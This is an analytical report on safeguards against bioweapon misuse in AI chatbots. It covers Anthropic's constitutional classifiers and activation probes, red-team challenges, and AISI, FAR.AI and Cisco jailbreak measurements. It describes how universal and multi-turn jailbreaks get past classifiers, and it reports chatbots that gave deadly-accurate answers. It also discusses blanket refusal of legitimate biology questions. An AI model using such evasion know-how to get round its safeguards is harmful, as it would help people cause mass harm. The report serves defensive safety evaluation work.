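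The reply is right about the defender's costs, and it gives a reason why modest spending on filters might protect less than it appears to. It still leaves the attacker's costs unknown. A developer could also use an expensive filter selectively. If 2% of conversations touch on biology, checking only those with a filter as expensive as the model would add about 2% to the computing bill. But if a cheap filter picks out the 2%, an attacker who can disguise the subject gets past both. The theorem doesn't cover a first stage that reads the model's internal activations, as Fable 5's probe does.

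## Safeguards against bioweapon misuse after the 2025 capability thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided that their newest models might give real help to someone making a biological weapon. This risk gave both companies a stronger reason to stop jailbreaks than embarrassing screenshots had.

### What the companies set out to stop

Anthropic's policy grades safeguards by AI Safety Level. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the third level, ASL-3, is meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of their weights. The company began preparing for ASL-3 when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to ship under the new standard. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the capability threshold, and it wrote that it might remove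 or adjust the protections if later tests showed that the model fell short. At the same launch, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which it judged less dangerous, under the lower standard, ASL-2.

The policy also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to prevent jailbreaks. It lets the company release a model past the threshold only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As long as Anthropic followed its own rules, it had to stop certain jailbreaks to sell its best product.

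The ASL-3 measures targeted a small subset of jailbreaks, and Anthropic described them as "narrowly focused" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wanted to prevent extended help with a whole process, beyond what people could already do without a language model, and it named universal jailbreaks as a target. In another document, it said it was most worried about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which draw out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a subject. The scope excluded jailbreaks that produced one answer, repeated a textbook or unlocked a fraudulent email, so it came close to a written statement of what the company would tolerate.

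The safeguards' narrow scope fits the underinvestment explanation, since Anthropic invested where it feared a catastrophe and accepted failure elsewhere. But the narrow scope also made the task easier. Few people need detailed help with nerve agents, so a classifier can block many requests about them before many customers notice.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, as having "High" capability in biology. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards at that level. Fortune (2025) listed them as refusals, systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review, strict rules for blocking risky content, quicker responses to problems, and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same designation in August. According to Digital Trends, the company said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5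 could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. Both companies therefore acted on suspicion without waiting for proof.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described Anthropic's main defense four months before Opus 4 came out. The developer first writes a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's post announcing the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a rule that permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones because the classifier learns from them where to stop blocking.

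Anthropic then uses a "helpful-only" model, a version that never learned to refuse, to turn the rules into training examples. Suppose the library from the earlier example wrote rules that let its chatbot describe a detective novel's setting but not reveal the murderer. The helpful-only model would write thousands of questions about novels, along with answers that spoil the ending and answers that don't. Software would then translate these examples, reword them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program would generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors would supply ordinary, harmless conversations as examples of what the classifier should allow.

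This procedure addresses one of the two causes that Wei and colleagues gave for the failure of refusal training, which is that the training covers too few situations. If the classifier's training examples include Finnish, a user can no longer evade the rule by asking in Finnish. The procedure also avoids the conflict between helpfulness and safety, because the classifier isn't trained to follow the user's instructions.

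Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the user's message and estimates whether it asks for something forbidden. Anthropic also trained it to block messages that try to set up a code with the model, the trick Glukhov and colleagues used in their proof about filters that see only the answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it and estimates, after every fragment of text, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold.

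People want to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to judge the answer before it is complete. Its training labels apply only to whole answers. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one might go on to include harmful material. Ordinary training would push the classifier toward a 50% estimate of harm for the shared paragraph. Sharma and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by gradually switching, during training, from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. In use, the highest estimate determines whether an answer is stopped, because the system can't reverse a decision to stop.

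### The two tests of early 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs contests for finding security flaws. They chose 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to find a single technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons, for a top reward of $15,000. They received a description of the system and, unlike a criminal, could learn which of their answers had succeeded before trying again.

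To define success, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question and listed the key facts in its answers. An answer from the guarded model succeeded if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. For example, if the unguarded model typically gave a mystery novel's murderer, weapon, motive and decisive clue, an answer with any two of the four would succeed.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter rule that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant answered six questions, even with all their submitted techniques combined. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with four reports succeeding on the hardest and more than thirty on the easiest. Many of the higher scores came from long, rambling answers that earned points but weren't very useful, so participants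 may have been exploiting the grader more than getting past the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports and may be too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, which would not draw many professionals away from other work.

The result's main weakness is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that this made it undeployable.

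They then built a deployable second version. They wrote a much longer list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds, varied the training examples more, and replaced the large classifiers with smaller ones. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers running. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance, though refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. No human testers had attacked this version when the paper appeared, so its good results came from automated attacks. The prototype had also produced good results, but with a 44% refusal rate.

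In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge. Participants tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons while the classifiers were running. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and all of them got an answer to the first question. Nobody got answers to all eight until the sixth day, and four people had done so by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak, another came close, and the other two had used techniques that did not carry over from one question to the next. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

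Every participant could thus get an answer to a single question, while finding a reusable technique took the whole group most of a week. An instant automatic grader helped the participants, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary service, Anthropic could have watched for accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retrained the classifiers on successful attacks. It also announced the large cash prizes only on the third day, about three days before the first successes.

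### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the older design's input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The older output classifier read the answer without the question, so it could miss answers whose meaning depended on the question. Glukhov and colleagues' proof does not apply to an exchange classifier.

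The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, the researchers added a lighter first stage that checks every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to the better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because an alarm doesn't block the conversation. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the model's internal activations, the same kind of detector that Anthropic later put on Fable 5.

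A probe takes very little compute because it uses signals the model has already computed. For one public model of moderate size, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each fragment of text, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe faces the same difficulty with partial answers as the older output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues handled it by changing how much each fragment counts in training. If *z* is the probe's raw score for a fragment, averaged over the most recent sixteen, the fragment's weight is proportional to

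e^(*z*/*τ*),

where *τ* is a setting that they fixed at 1. A fragment with a score of −4 therefore counts about 400 times less than one with a score of 2. The probe pays almost no penalty for rating an innocent opening as harmless when the answer later becomes harmful, but it pays a heavy one for raising an alarm in an answer that stays innocent.

Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, and the researchers found that a probe paired with a small classifier stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did. The final system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

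Testers attacked four versions, using the same number of target questions, eight, for each. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues classified a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it produced answers that counted for more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Found per 100,000 attempts | Running cost relative to the oldest | Share of all traffic refused |
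|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the thirteen jailbreaks against the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours each. Testers found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours to find. They found none against the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing.

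This is progress, but it is less certain than the table suggests. If the final system had been as easy to break as the oldest, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The four systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed half the questions and raised the rewards during testing.

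The third system's results depended on who tested it. No participant in the reward program found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of program, so it is weaker evidence than 1,736 hours of testing suggests. AISI and FAR.AI also attacked versions of these classifiers, and their results help show how far the gains extend beyond Anthropic's own tests.

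Testers can also come close to a universal jailbreak without finding one. The one high-risk jailbreak against the final system elicited answers to at least six of the eight questions and took its finder 30 hours, or $4,500 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. The whole search took 1,736 hours, or about $260,000. That is a better guide to what a criminal without inside knowledge should expect to pay, because he can't know in advance that he will be the one who succeeds. This estimate rests on a single success, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

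Getting past the classifiers may also leave the attacker with a worse assistant. Cunningham and colleagues had Opus 4 answer hard multiple-choice science questions under two of the attacks that had worked against the older design. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other, where guessing would give 25%. They thought attackers could probably find methods that reduced performance less, since the two attacks differed so much.

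### What the companies spent

Only part of the cost of these safeguards is public. Rewards for testers are the best documented part and probably the smallest. Anthropic paid about $150,000 in the two tests of early 2025, which is probably less than it pays one senior researcher in a year, and later offered up to $35,000 for a single jailbreak.

Staff cost more. The January 2025 paper lists 42 authors, a few from outside Anthropic, and its successor lists 29, all at Anthropic. Some worked only on infrastructure or monitoring, and many presumably had other duties. The team was still large compared with those in the academic work described earlier, where a few researchers typically built a defense and then went on to other work.

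Running costs were the largest monetary expense, at least at first. With an overhead of 23.7%, a company spending $100 million on answering users would spend nearly $24 million more on screening. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that this made the older system less practical. The final system costs 3.5% as much as the one it replaced. If the replaced system also added about 23.7% to the cost of answering, the new one adds less than 1%.

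The extra compute this protection requires fell by more than 95% in about a year, while test results improved or at least did not worsen. Ball and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out because it doesn't cover probes.

### The price in usefulness

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the main drawback of its biology safeguards was the queries they blocked, rather than their expense as before. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, after tests showed that it could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant help. The alternative was to withhold the entire model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

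On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut the number of biology conversations passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could again ask about their test results, symptoms and homework, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to exempt harmless uses, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. It reported that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful material and dual-use research. The announcement included no figures on whether jailbreaks had become easier to find.

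Requests about professional biology, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for drug development. The difficulty is intrinsic to the subject, because a sophisticated attacker can present a weapon project as legitimate research. Scientists have to grow a live virus to make some vaccines, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore verifies who is asking, through a program that gives approved life scientists a more permissive version of its safeguards. OpenAI has similar arrangements for approved researchers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

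The usual measure of over-refusal obscures this problem because it averages over all users. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 comes from a working virologist. A classifier that blocked all of those conversations and no others would be useless to virologists, yet it would refuse only 0.05% of traffic, the same rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported as a success. Cunningham and colleagues don't show that this happened, but their average refusal rate doesn't rule it out.

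The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude's restrictions had already hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends, which summarized the report, added that OpenAI's executives had been reluctant to let models refuse many biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers depended on the models. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often.

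The two companies seem to have made the same tradeoff differently. If so, part of what looks like underinvestment at OpenAI was a choice about whom to inconvenience, which a larger safety budget would not have settled.

### What ChatGPT told its users

The same Journal investigation, published on July 25, 2026, is the best public evidence of how the safeguards performed in ordinary use. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarized its main finding that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025, and that the chatbot answered. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some instructions were simple enough for a high school student to follow.

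OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police. US law didn't require it to, as CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) noted. The company told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, and that it refers conversations to the authorities when it sees a credible danger. It also said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. A spokesperson called its current measures "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

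The investigation also partly supports the claim that low stakes explain the early neglect. When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI found that its models weren't especially good at biology or chemistry, and it worried little about dangerous users. By 2024, its tests reportedly showed that long questioning could draw out increasingly dangerous guidance. In 2025, employees predicted that the models might soon give meaningful help to people with little training. OpenAI therefore knew about the weakness for at least a year before it announced its strongest safeguards.

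The Decoder, citing the Journal, reported that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release and that OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating that fall. The later GPT-5.6 models are designated "High". If the account is accurate, OpenAI let dangerous answers through despite having a formal threshold, a published policy and a dedicated classifier.

It is less clear that this was a failure to stop jailbreaks. The summaries do not show how many of the users had to get around a refusal and how many simply asked, or how many meant harm, since some could have been testing the chatbot. Most asked about poisons, while the thresholds exist mainly because of weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. OpenAI found these users, so its monitoring worked to some extent, but only after they had their answers. Redwood Research's 2024 proposal also relied on catching people,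 but would have had them referred to the FBI.

Other companies' chatbots had the same problem. Users sent similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Researchers at the networking company Cisco told the Journal that they had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. This result and Anthropic's thousands of hours of testing concern different things. Cisco reported drawing out potentially dangerous answers, whereas Anthropic's testers needed one technique that worked on every question in a set. The public challenge had already shown that the first answer can be easy to get even when the eighth is very hard.

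Some attackers avoid the classifiers' restrictions by getting access they shouldn't have, such as an approved account, and even an excellent classifier may not help much against them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but it concluded that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls" and that it would need to verify users and their institutions.

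### Money or a new technique

The underinvestment explanation says that developers could have done this sooner, so it matters whether Anthropic mostly spent more or mostly discovered something.

Much of the method was old by 2025, and nothing in the first design depended on a discovery made in 2024. Researchers had published work on linear probes in 2016 and on automated red-teaming in 2022. OpenAI had trained safety classifiers for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic had already used a list of written principles to train Claude, in a process similar to the one it later used to train its classifiers.

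Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust. More training examples helped a lot, and a greater variety of rewordings generally helped too. A company can buy all three improvements, so these results are consistent with robustness rising with spending.

However, money alone would not have been enough, because paying for a second copy of a model to check the first would have produced a worse defense. The researchers tried several prompts instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter. These filters cost more to run than the specially trained classifiers, refused more harmless requests and stopped fewer attacks. The training method was a real contribution, though a modest amount of experimentation might have produced it earlier.

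Model quality is the best reason to doubt that a 2023 version would have worked as well. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5, and the helpful-only model that wrote their training data had to be good enough at chemistry to write convincing examples. In 2023, developers would have had weaker models for both jobs. But the models they were protecting would also have been weaker and could have provided less dangerous information, so this may not have mattered much.

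The later gains depended more on technique. Better use of the model's own signals, the new weighting in training and a more efficient arrangement of the stages cut the running cost to a small fraction of its earlier level. Cunningham and colleagues found that training the probe on more than about a quarter of their data brought no further improvement, so more data would not have replaced the new technique for that component. A company could probably have had a rough version of this protection in 2023, but at a noticeably higher cost and with many more refusals of chemists' legitimate requests. It would have had to accept both drawbacks at a time when its models could do little harm in biology.

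## Outside tests across subjects, developers and model generations

A company that tests its own safeguards chooses the attackers, the questions and the passing score, and it usually compares a new model only with its predecessor. Two outside groups have tested models from several developers. AISI recorded how long its experts took to break each model, and FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend. Nobody assigned strong safeguards to models at random, so other differences between the models could also affect each comparison.

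### Ten minutes and seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For each one, AISI measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes, because an existing public attack worked on it. Jailbreaking the later model took more than seven hours, and AISI had to develop a new attack. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well. AISI estimated that the later model took about forty times as much expert effort and expected that a novice would need far longer.

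AISI mentioned several layers of defense that developers had added in the period it studied, including new safety training, monitoring systems such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and quickly repairing universal jailbreaks. All of these cost money, so the result fits the prediction that the effort an attack requires rises steeply with spending on defense, though it is harder to say how steeply.

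The seven hours include the time spent inventing an attack, while the ten minutes cover only finding and applying one that somebody else had invented. If the public attack took its inventor two hours, for example, inventing one became about three and a half times as hard, not forty times. For the public, though, ten minutes is the right figure, because anyone could have used the same attack.

Luck may also account for part of the gap. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any given minute until something works, the times for two equally robust models would differ at least 42-fold in about 5% of pairs. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but AISI has studied more than 30 systems and chose this pair to illustrate progress, so the typical gap is probably smaller. AISI also did not name the models or say that one company made both, so part of the gap may reflect differences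 between companies rather than generations.

The testers also improved between the two tests, as Davies acknowledged, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. With the skills they had six months earlier, they might have needed much longer than seven hours on the later model, or given up.

Nobody can easily repeat the test to find out, because AISI reports its attacks to developers so they can repair the weaknesses. The seven-hour figure applies to the model before those repairs, and a criminal who started afterward would have faced a somewhat different system.

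At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, the cost of the search rose from $25 to about $1,050. An organized criminal group could afford that if it could hire someone as skilled as AISI's testers. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. This is more worrying for defenders than the two attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers, which greatly lowered Opus 4's science scores.

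### One model on two subjects

Davies's team needed five hours to break one model on biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. This is in some ways better evidence than the comparison between generations, because the company, the underlying model and the testers were the same. The roughly thirtyfold difference counts against the strong form of the difficulty explanation.

Davies attributed the gap to the company's dedicated investment in a narrow set of requests. AISI explained that such a gap can arise when a developer builds a component, such as an extra monitoring model, for only one category of misuse, which leaves the other categories about as exposed as before. The ten minutes for other subjects match the time AISI needed to break the older model on biology.

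However, the subjects differ in more than spending. Categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, as AISI pointed out, so a company could spend as much on blocking fraud requests as on blocking biology requests and gain much less. The comparison shows that robustness can improve a lot in at least one subject, but not what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

Protection was also uneven within subjects. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, so getting a single answer may take far less than five hours.

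### Similar models from different developers

Davies also compared the latest models from different developers. His team broke some in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. AISI's report describes the same kind of gap between two recent models on biological misuse, so a difference in subject does not explain it. A tenfold gap between single searches is weak evidence by itself, since under the assumption above luck would produce a gap at least that large in almost one pair out of five. AISI's broader testing makes luck less likely, because it found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

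AISI wrote that such differences usually come from how much effort and resources a company has put into building, testing and deploying its defenses, and from which systems it chooses to protect most strongly. AISI is well placed to judge because it works closely with several developers, but neither it nor the companies publish what is spent on defenses. Readers can see how many hours attackers needed, but they largely have to trust AISI about the cause.

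The more robust models might simply be more capable in general. AISI tested this with data from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked AI agents in a range of situations. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a standard test of general ability, with the average success rate of a selection of the contest's attacks, and found the weak trend mentioned earlier, a correlation of about 0.3.

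Even that may overstate what ability contributes, because newer models tend to be both more capable and better defended, so a weak trend could appear even if ability did nothing. AISI also noted that greater ability can help an attacker, because a capable model may understand messages that a weaker monitoring system cannot read. The contest measured average attack success across many kinds of misuse, while the forty-fold gain came from a search for one universal jailbreak in biology. The two results are on different scales, so they cannot be used to work out exactly how much more effort matters than ability.

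The evidence therefore better supports Davies's claim that smarter models did not drive the improvement than the claim that targeted effort did, because only the weak trend was measured, not the companies' effort.

### What FAR.AI counted as a universal jailbreak

The results of expert searches depend on who does the searching. FAR.AI reduced this problem in its *AI Security Leaderboard* by running the same set of attacks against every model. Its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most from public sources, that could be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. In June and July 2026, they tried these on flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through the companies' APIs.

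The requests covered chemical, biological, and radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests on each subject. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject, or 54 of the 72. Cunningham and colleagues required the same proportion for a "high-risk" jailbreak, six answers out of eight, but with one-ninth as many questions. An answer counted only if automated graders judged that it complied with the request, was relevant, and contained at least half of the harmful information they were looking for. The graders did not check whether the information was correct.

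FAR.AI first tested each attack on eight requests per subject, because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 more requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
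|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, but 77% of them were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. None was universal in any subject against Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. FAR.AI ran its first round of tests on the two strongest models at a medium reasoning setting, which probably put them at a disadvantage, since models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more.

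### How FAR.AI put a price on an attack

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be reasonably sure that it is reliable, so FAR.AI also estimated what one careful attacker would expect to pay. This attacker takes the attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests, and discards any that work on fewer than half. The attacker tests each remaining attack on 103 requests, enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time, and stops at the first that passes.

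Suppose each attempt costs 20 cents, one attack in ten passes the first step, and one in twenty is universal. The attacker makes eight attempts with every attack and another 95 with each one that passes, an average of 17.5 per attack. Trying twenty attacks therefore takes 350 attempts and costs $70. FAR.AI then raises this estimate if the successful attacks are near-duplicates.

For the models that nobody broke, the cost estimate is a lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand attacks of that kind would succeed. An attacker would have to try more than 330 of them, on average, to find one that works. The limit of about $14,000 applies only to attacks from FAR.AI's collection. Some other kind of attack might cost much less, or there might be no attack that works.

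FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out labor because they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. AISI's hours count an expert's time but leave out computing. The $58 for Grok 4.5 and the $25 for AISI's ten-minute attack are therefore not directly comparable. FAR.AI's figures also depend on what each company charges for its model, so a more expensive model looks somewhat harder to break. These charges don't affect the number of jailbreaks found.

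FAR.AI concluded in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It reasoned that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. This is some of the best evidence for the underinvestment explanation, because four companies with leading models faced the same attacks in the same few weeks, and two of them had not adopted defenses their competitors had publicly described.

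FAR.AI built its standard from attacks that the best-defended models already resist, so a developer whose model fails has lagged behind its peers, but passing does not show that jailbreaks are a solved problem. FAR.AI also credited the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company that started in 2026 could copy the published methods immediately but might need months to make them work as well.

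### The missing biology jailbreaks

Even the two weaker models resisted in one subject. The table shows what FAR.AI's careful attacker would expect to pay.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $102 | $307 |
| Biological weapons | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |

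The ranking of the other subjects depends on how cost is estimated. By simple average, Grok 4.5 was weakest on cyberattacks, at $24 a jailbreak, but the careful attacker would pay more for a jailbreak there than in any other subject where FAR.AI found one.

The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against the newer Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, FAR.AI found a similar or greater number against Grok 4.5. A general improvement in the model's judgment should have helped in every subject. Work by xAI on biology specifically would explain why only biology improved, although FAR.AI had no information about what the company did.

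This comparison also helps answer the objection that biology is unusually easy to defend. Few people have a legitimate need for help with chemical or nuclear weapons either, but universal jailbreaks worked on both models in those subjects. Having few legitimate users therefore does not make a subject safe unless the developer also works to defend it.

The requests are not perfectly matched across subjects. Outside specialists disagreed more about the chemistry and explosives requests, some of which could be read as innocent, so models may have answered them more readily. But nearly every model refused nearly all of those requests when FAR.AI submitted them without a jailbreak, and the specialists had no such doubts about the nuclear and cyber requests.

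A more serious problem is that FAR.AI's automated graders were worst at biology. Its staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cyber. If the graders missed a third of all harmful biology answers, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

That cannot be the whole explanation. The graders missed 27% of successes on explosives, which by the same reasoning would cap the score at 73%, yet FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both models, as well as ten for biology on Grok 4.3. The misses probably cluster in certain kinds of answers, so they don't affect some attacks. The graders may have missed a few biology jailbreaks, but the same graders scored both versions of Grok, so their errors are unlikely to explain the change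 between the two.

The fall from ten to zero may still exaggerate the improvement, because FAR.AI counts only attacks that succeed at least 75% of the time. If the success rate of all ten attacks had fallen only from 80% to 70%, the count would still be zero.

### Attacks that search for a way through

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. It acknowledged that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard therefore tests most thoroughly for the attacks that well-defended models are best at stopping, and it probably overstates how far ahead those models are.

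In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated attack technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. GPT-5.5 has a clean record on the leaderboard, but AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted. That jailbreak may no longer have worked when FAR.AI ran its tests, because developers fix what AISI reports to them. This is close to what the weak form of the difficulty explanation predicts.

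Cisco, which sells security products and so benefits when customers worry about AI models, also tested attacks that unfold over a conversation, including the five-exchange tests on biological weapons described earlier. Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (July 2026) that success rates reached 88%.

Even the strongest models did worse against attacks spread over several turns than against single messages. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a paper on closed models, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% with one message to 11.16% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Cisco concluded that no model it tested eliminated the risk from repeated attempts.

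Some of that rise may come from the attacker having more chances. Five independent tries at 2.19% each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, close to the figure for Claude. Five tries at 2.74% each would do so about 13% of the time, roughly half the figure for GPT-5.4. If Cisco's conversations ran to about five turns, the conversation itself seems to have helped the attacker against GPT-5.4.

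Cisco's results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in recent Claude and GPT models, because Cisco counted individual successes and did not require an attack to be reusable. Single-message attacks also succeeded mostly on a few kinds of content, including profanity, hate speech and specialized advice. Companies have built their strongest classifiers for other subjects, so a high overall success rate shows little about how well models resist requests for help with weapons.

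The paper does support the comparison between developers. For every family of attack strategies Cisco tried, the success rate was 80 to 89 percentage points higher against the most vulnerable model than against the least vulnerable. The average success rate varied little between strategies. An attacker would therefore gain more by choosing a weaker model than by choosing a better strategy.

### Newer models

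A developer's low security ranking may not last long. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not* (2026), the August edition of security company F5's regular index, placed Claude Fable 5 first for both security and capability and Grok 4.5 last for security. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked xAI's Grok 4.7 High third with a score of 93.31, slightly above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. If the index is reliable, xAI rose from last to third within a few months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness barely responds to effort.

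The index deserves only modest weight, however. Fable 5 came first in August, but its successor, Fable 5.1, came seventh in the later edition, behind the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. That is odd if the index tracks the safeguards that FAR.AI could not break. A model can also rank higher by refusing more requests of every kind, harmless ones included. F5 has a commercial interest too, since it sells security products.

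OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests cover the model without the classifiers that protect it in ordinary use, so they measure refusal training.

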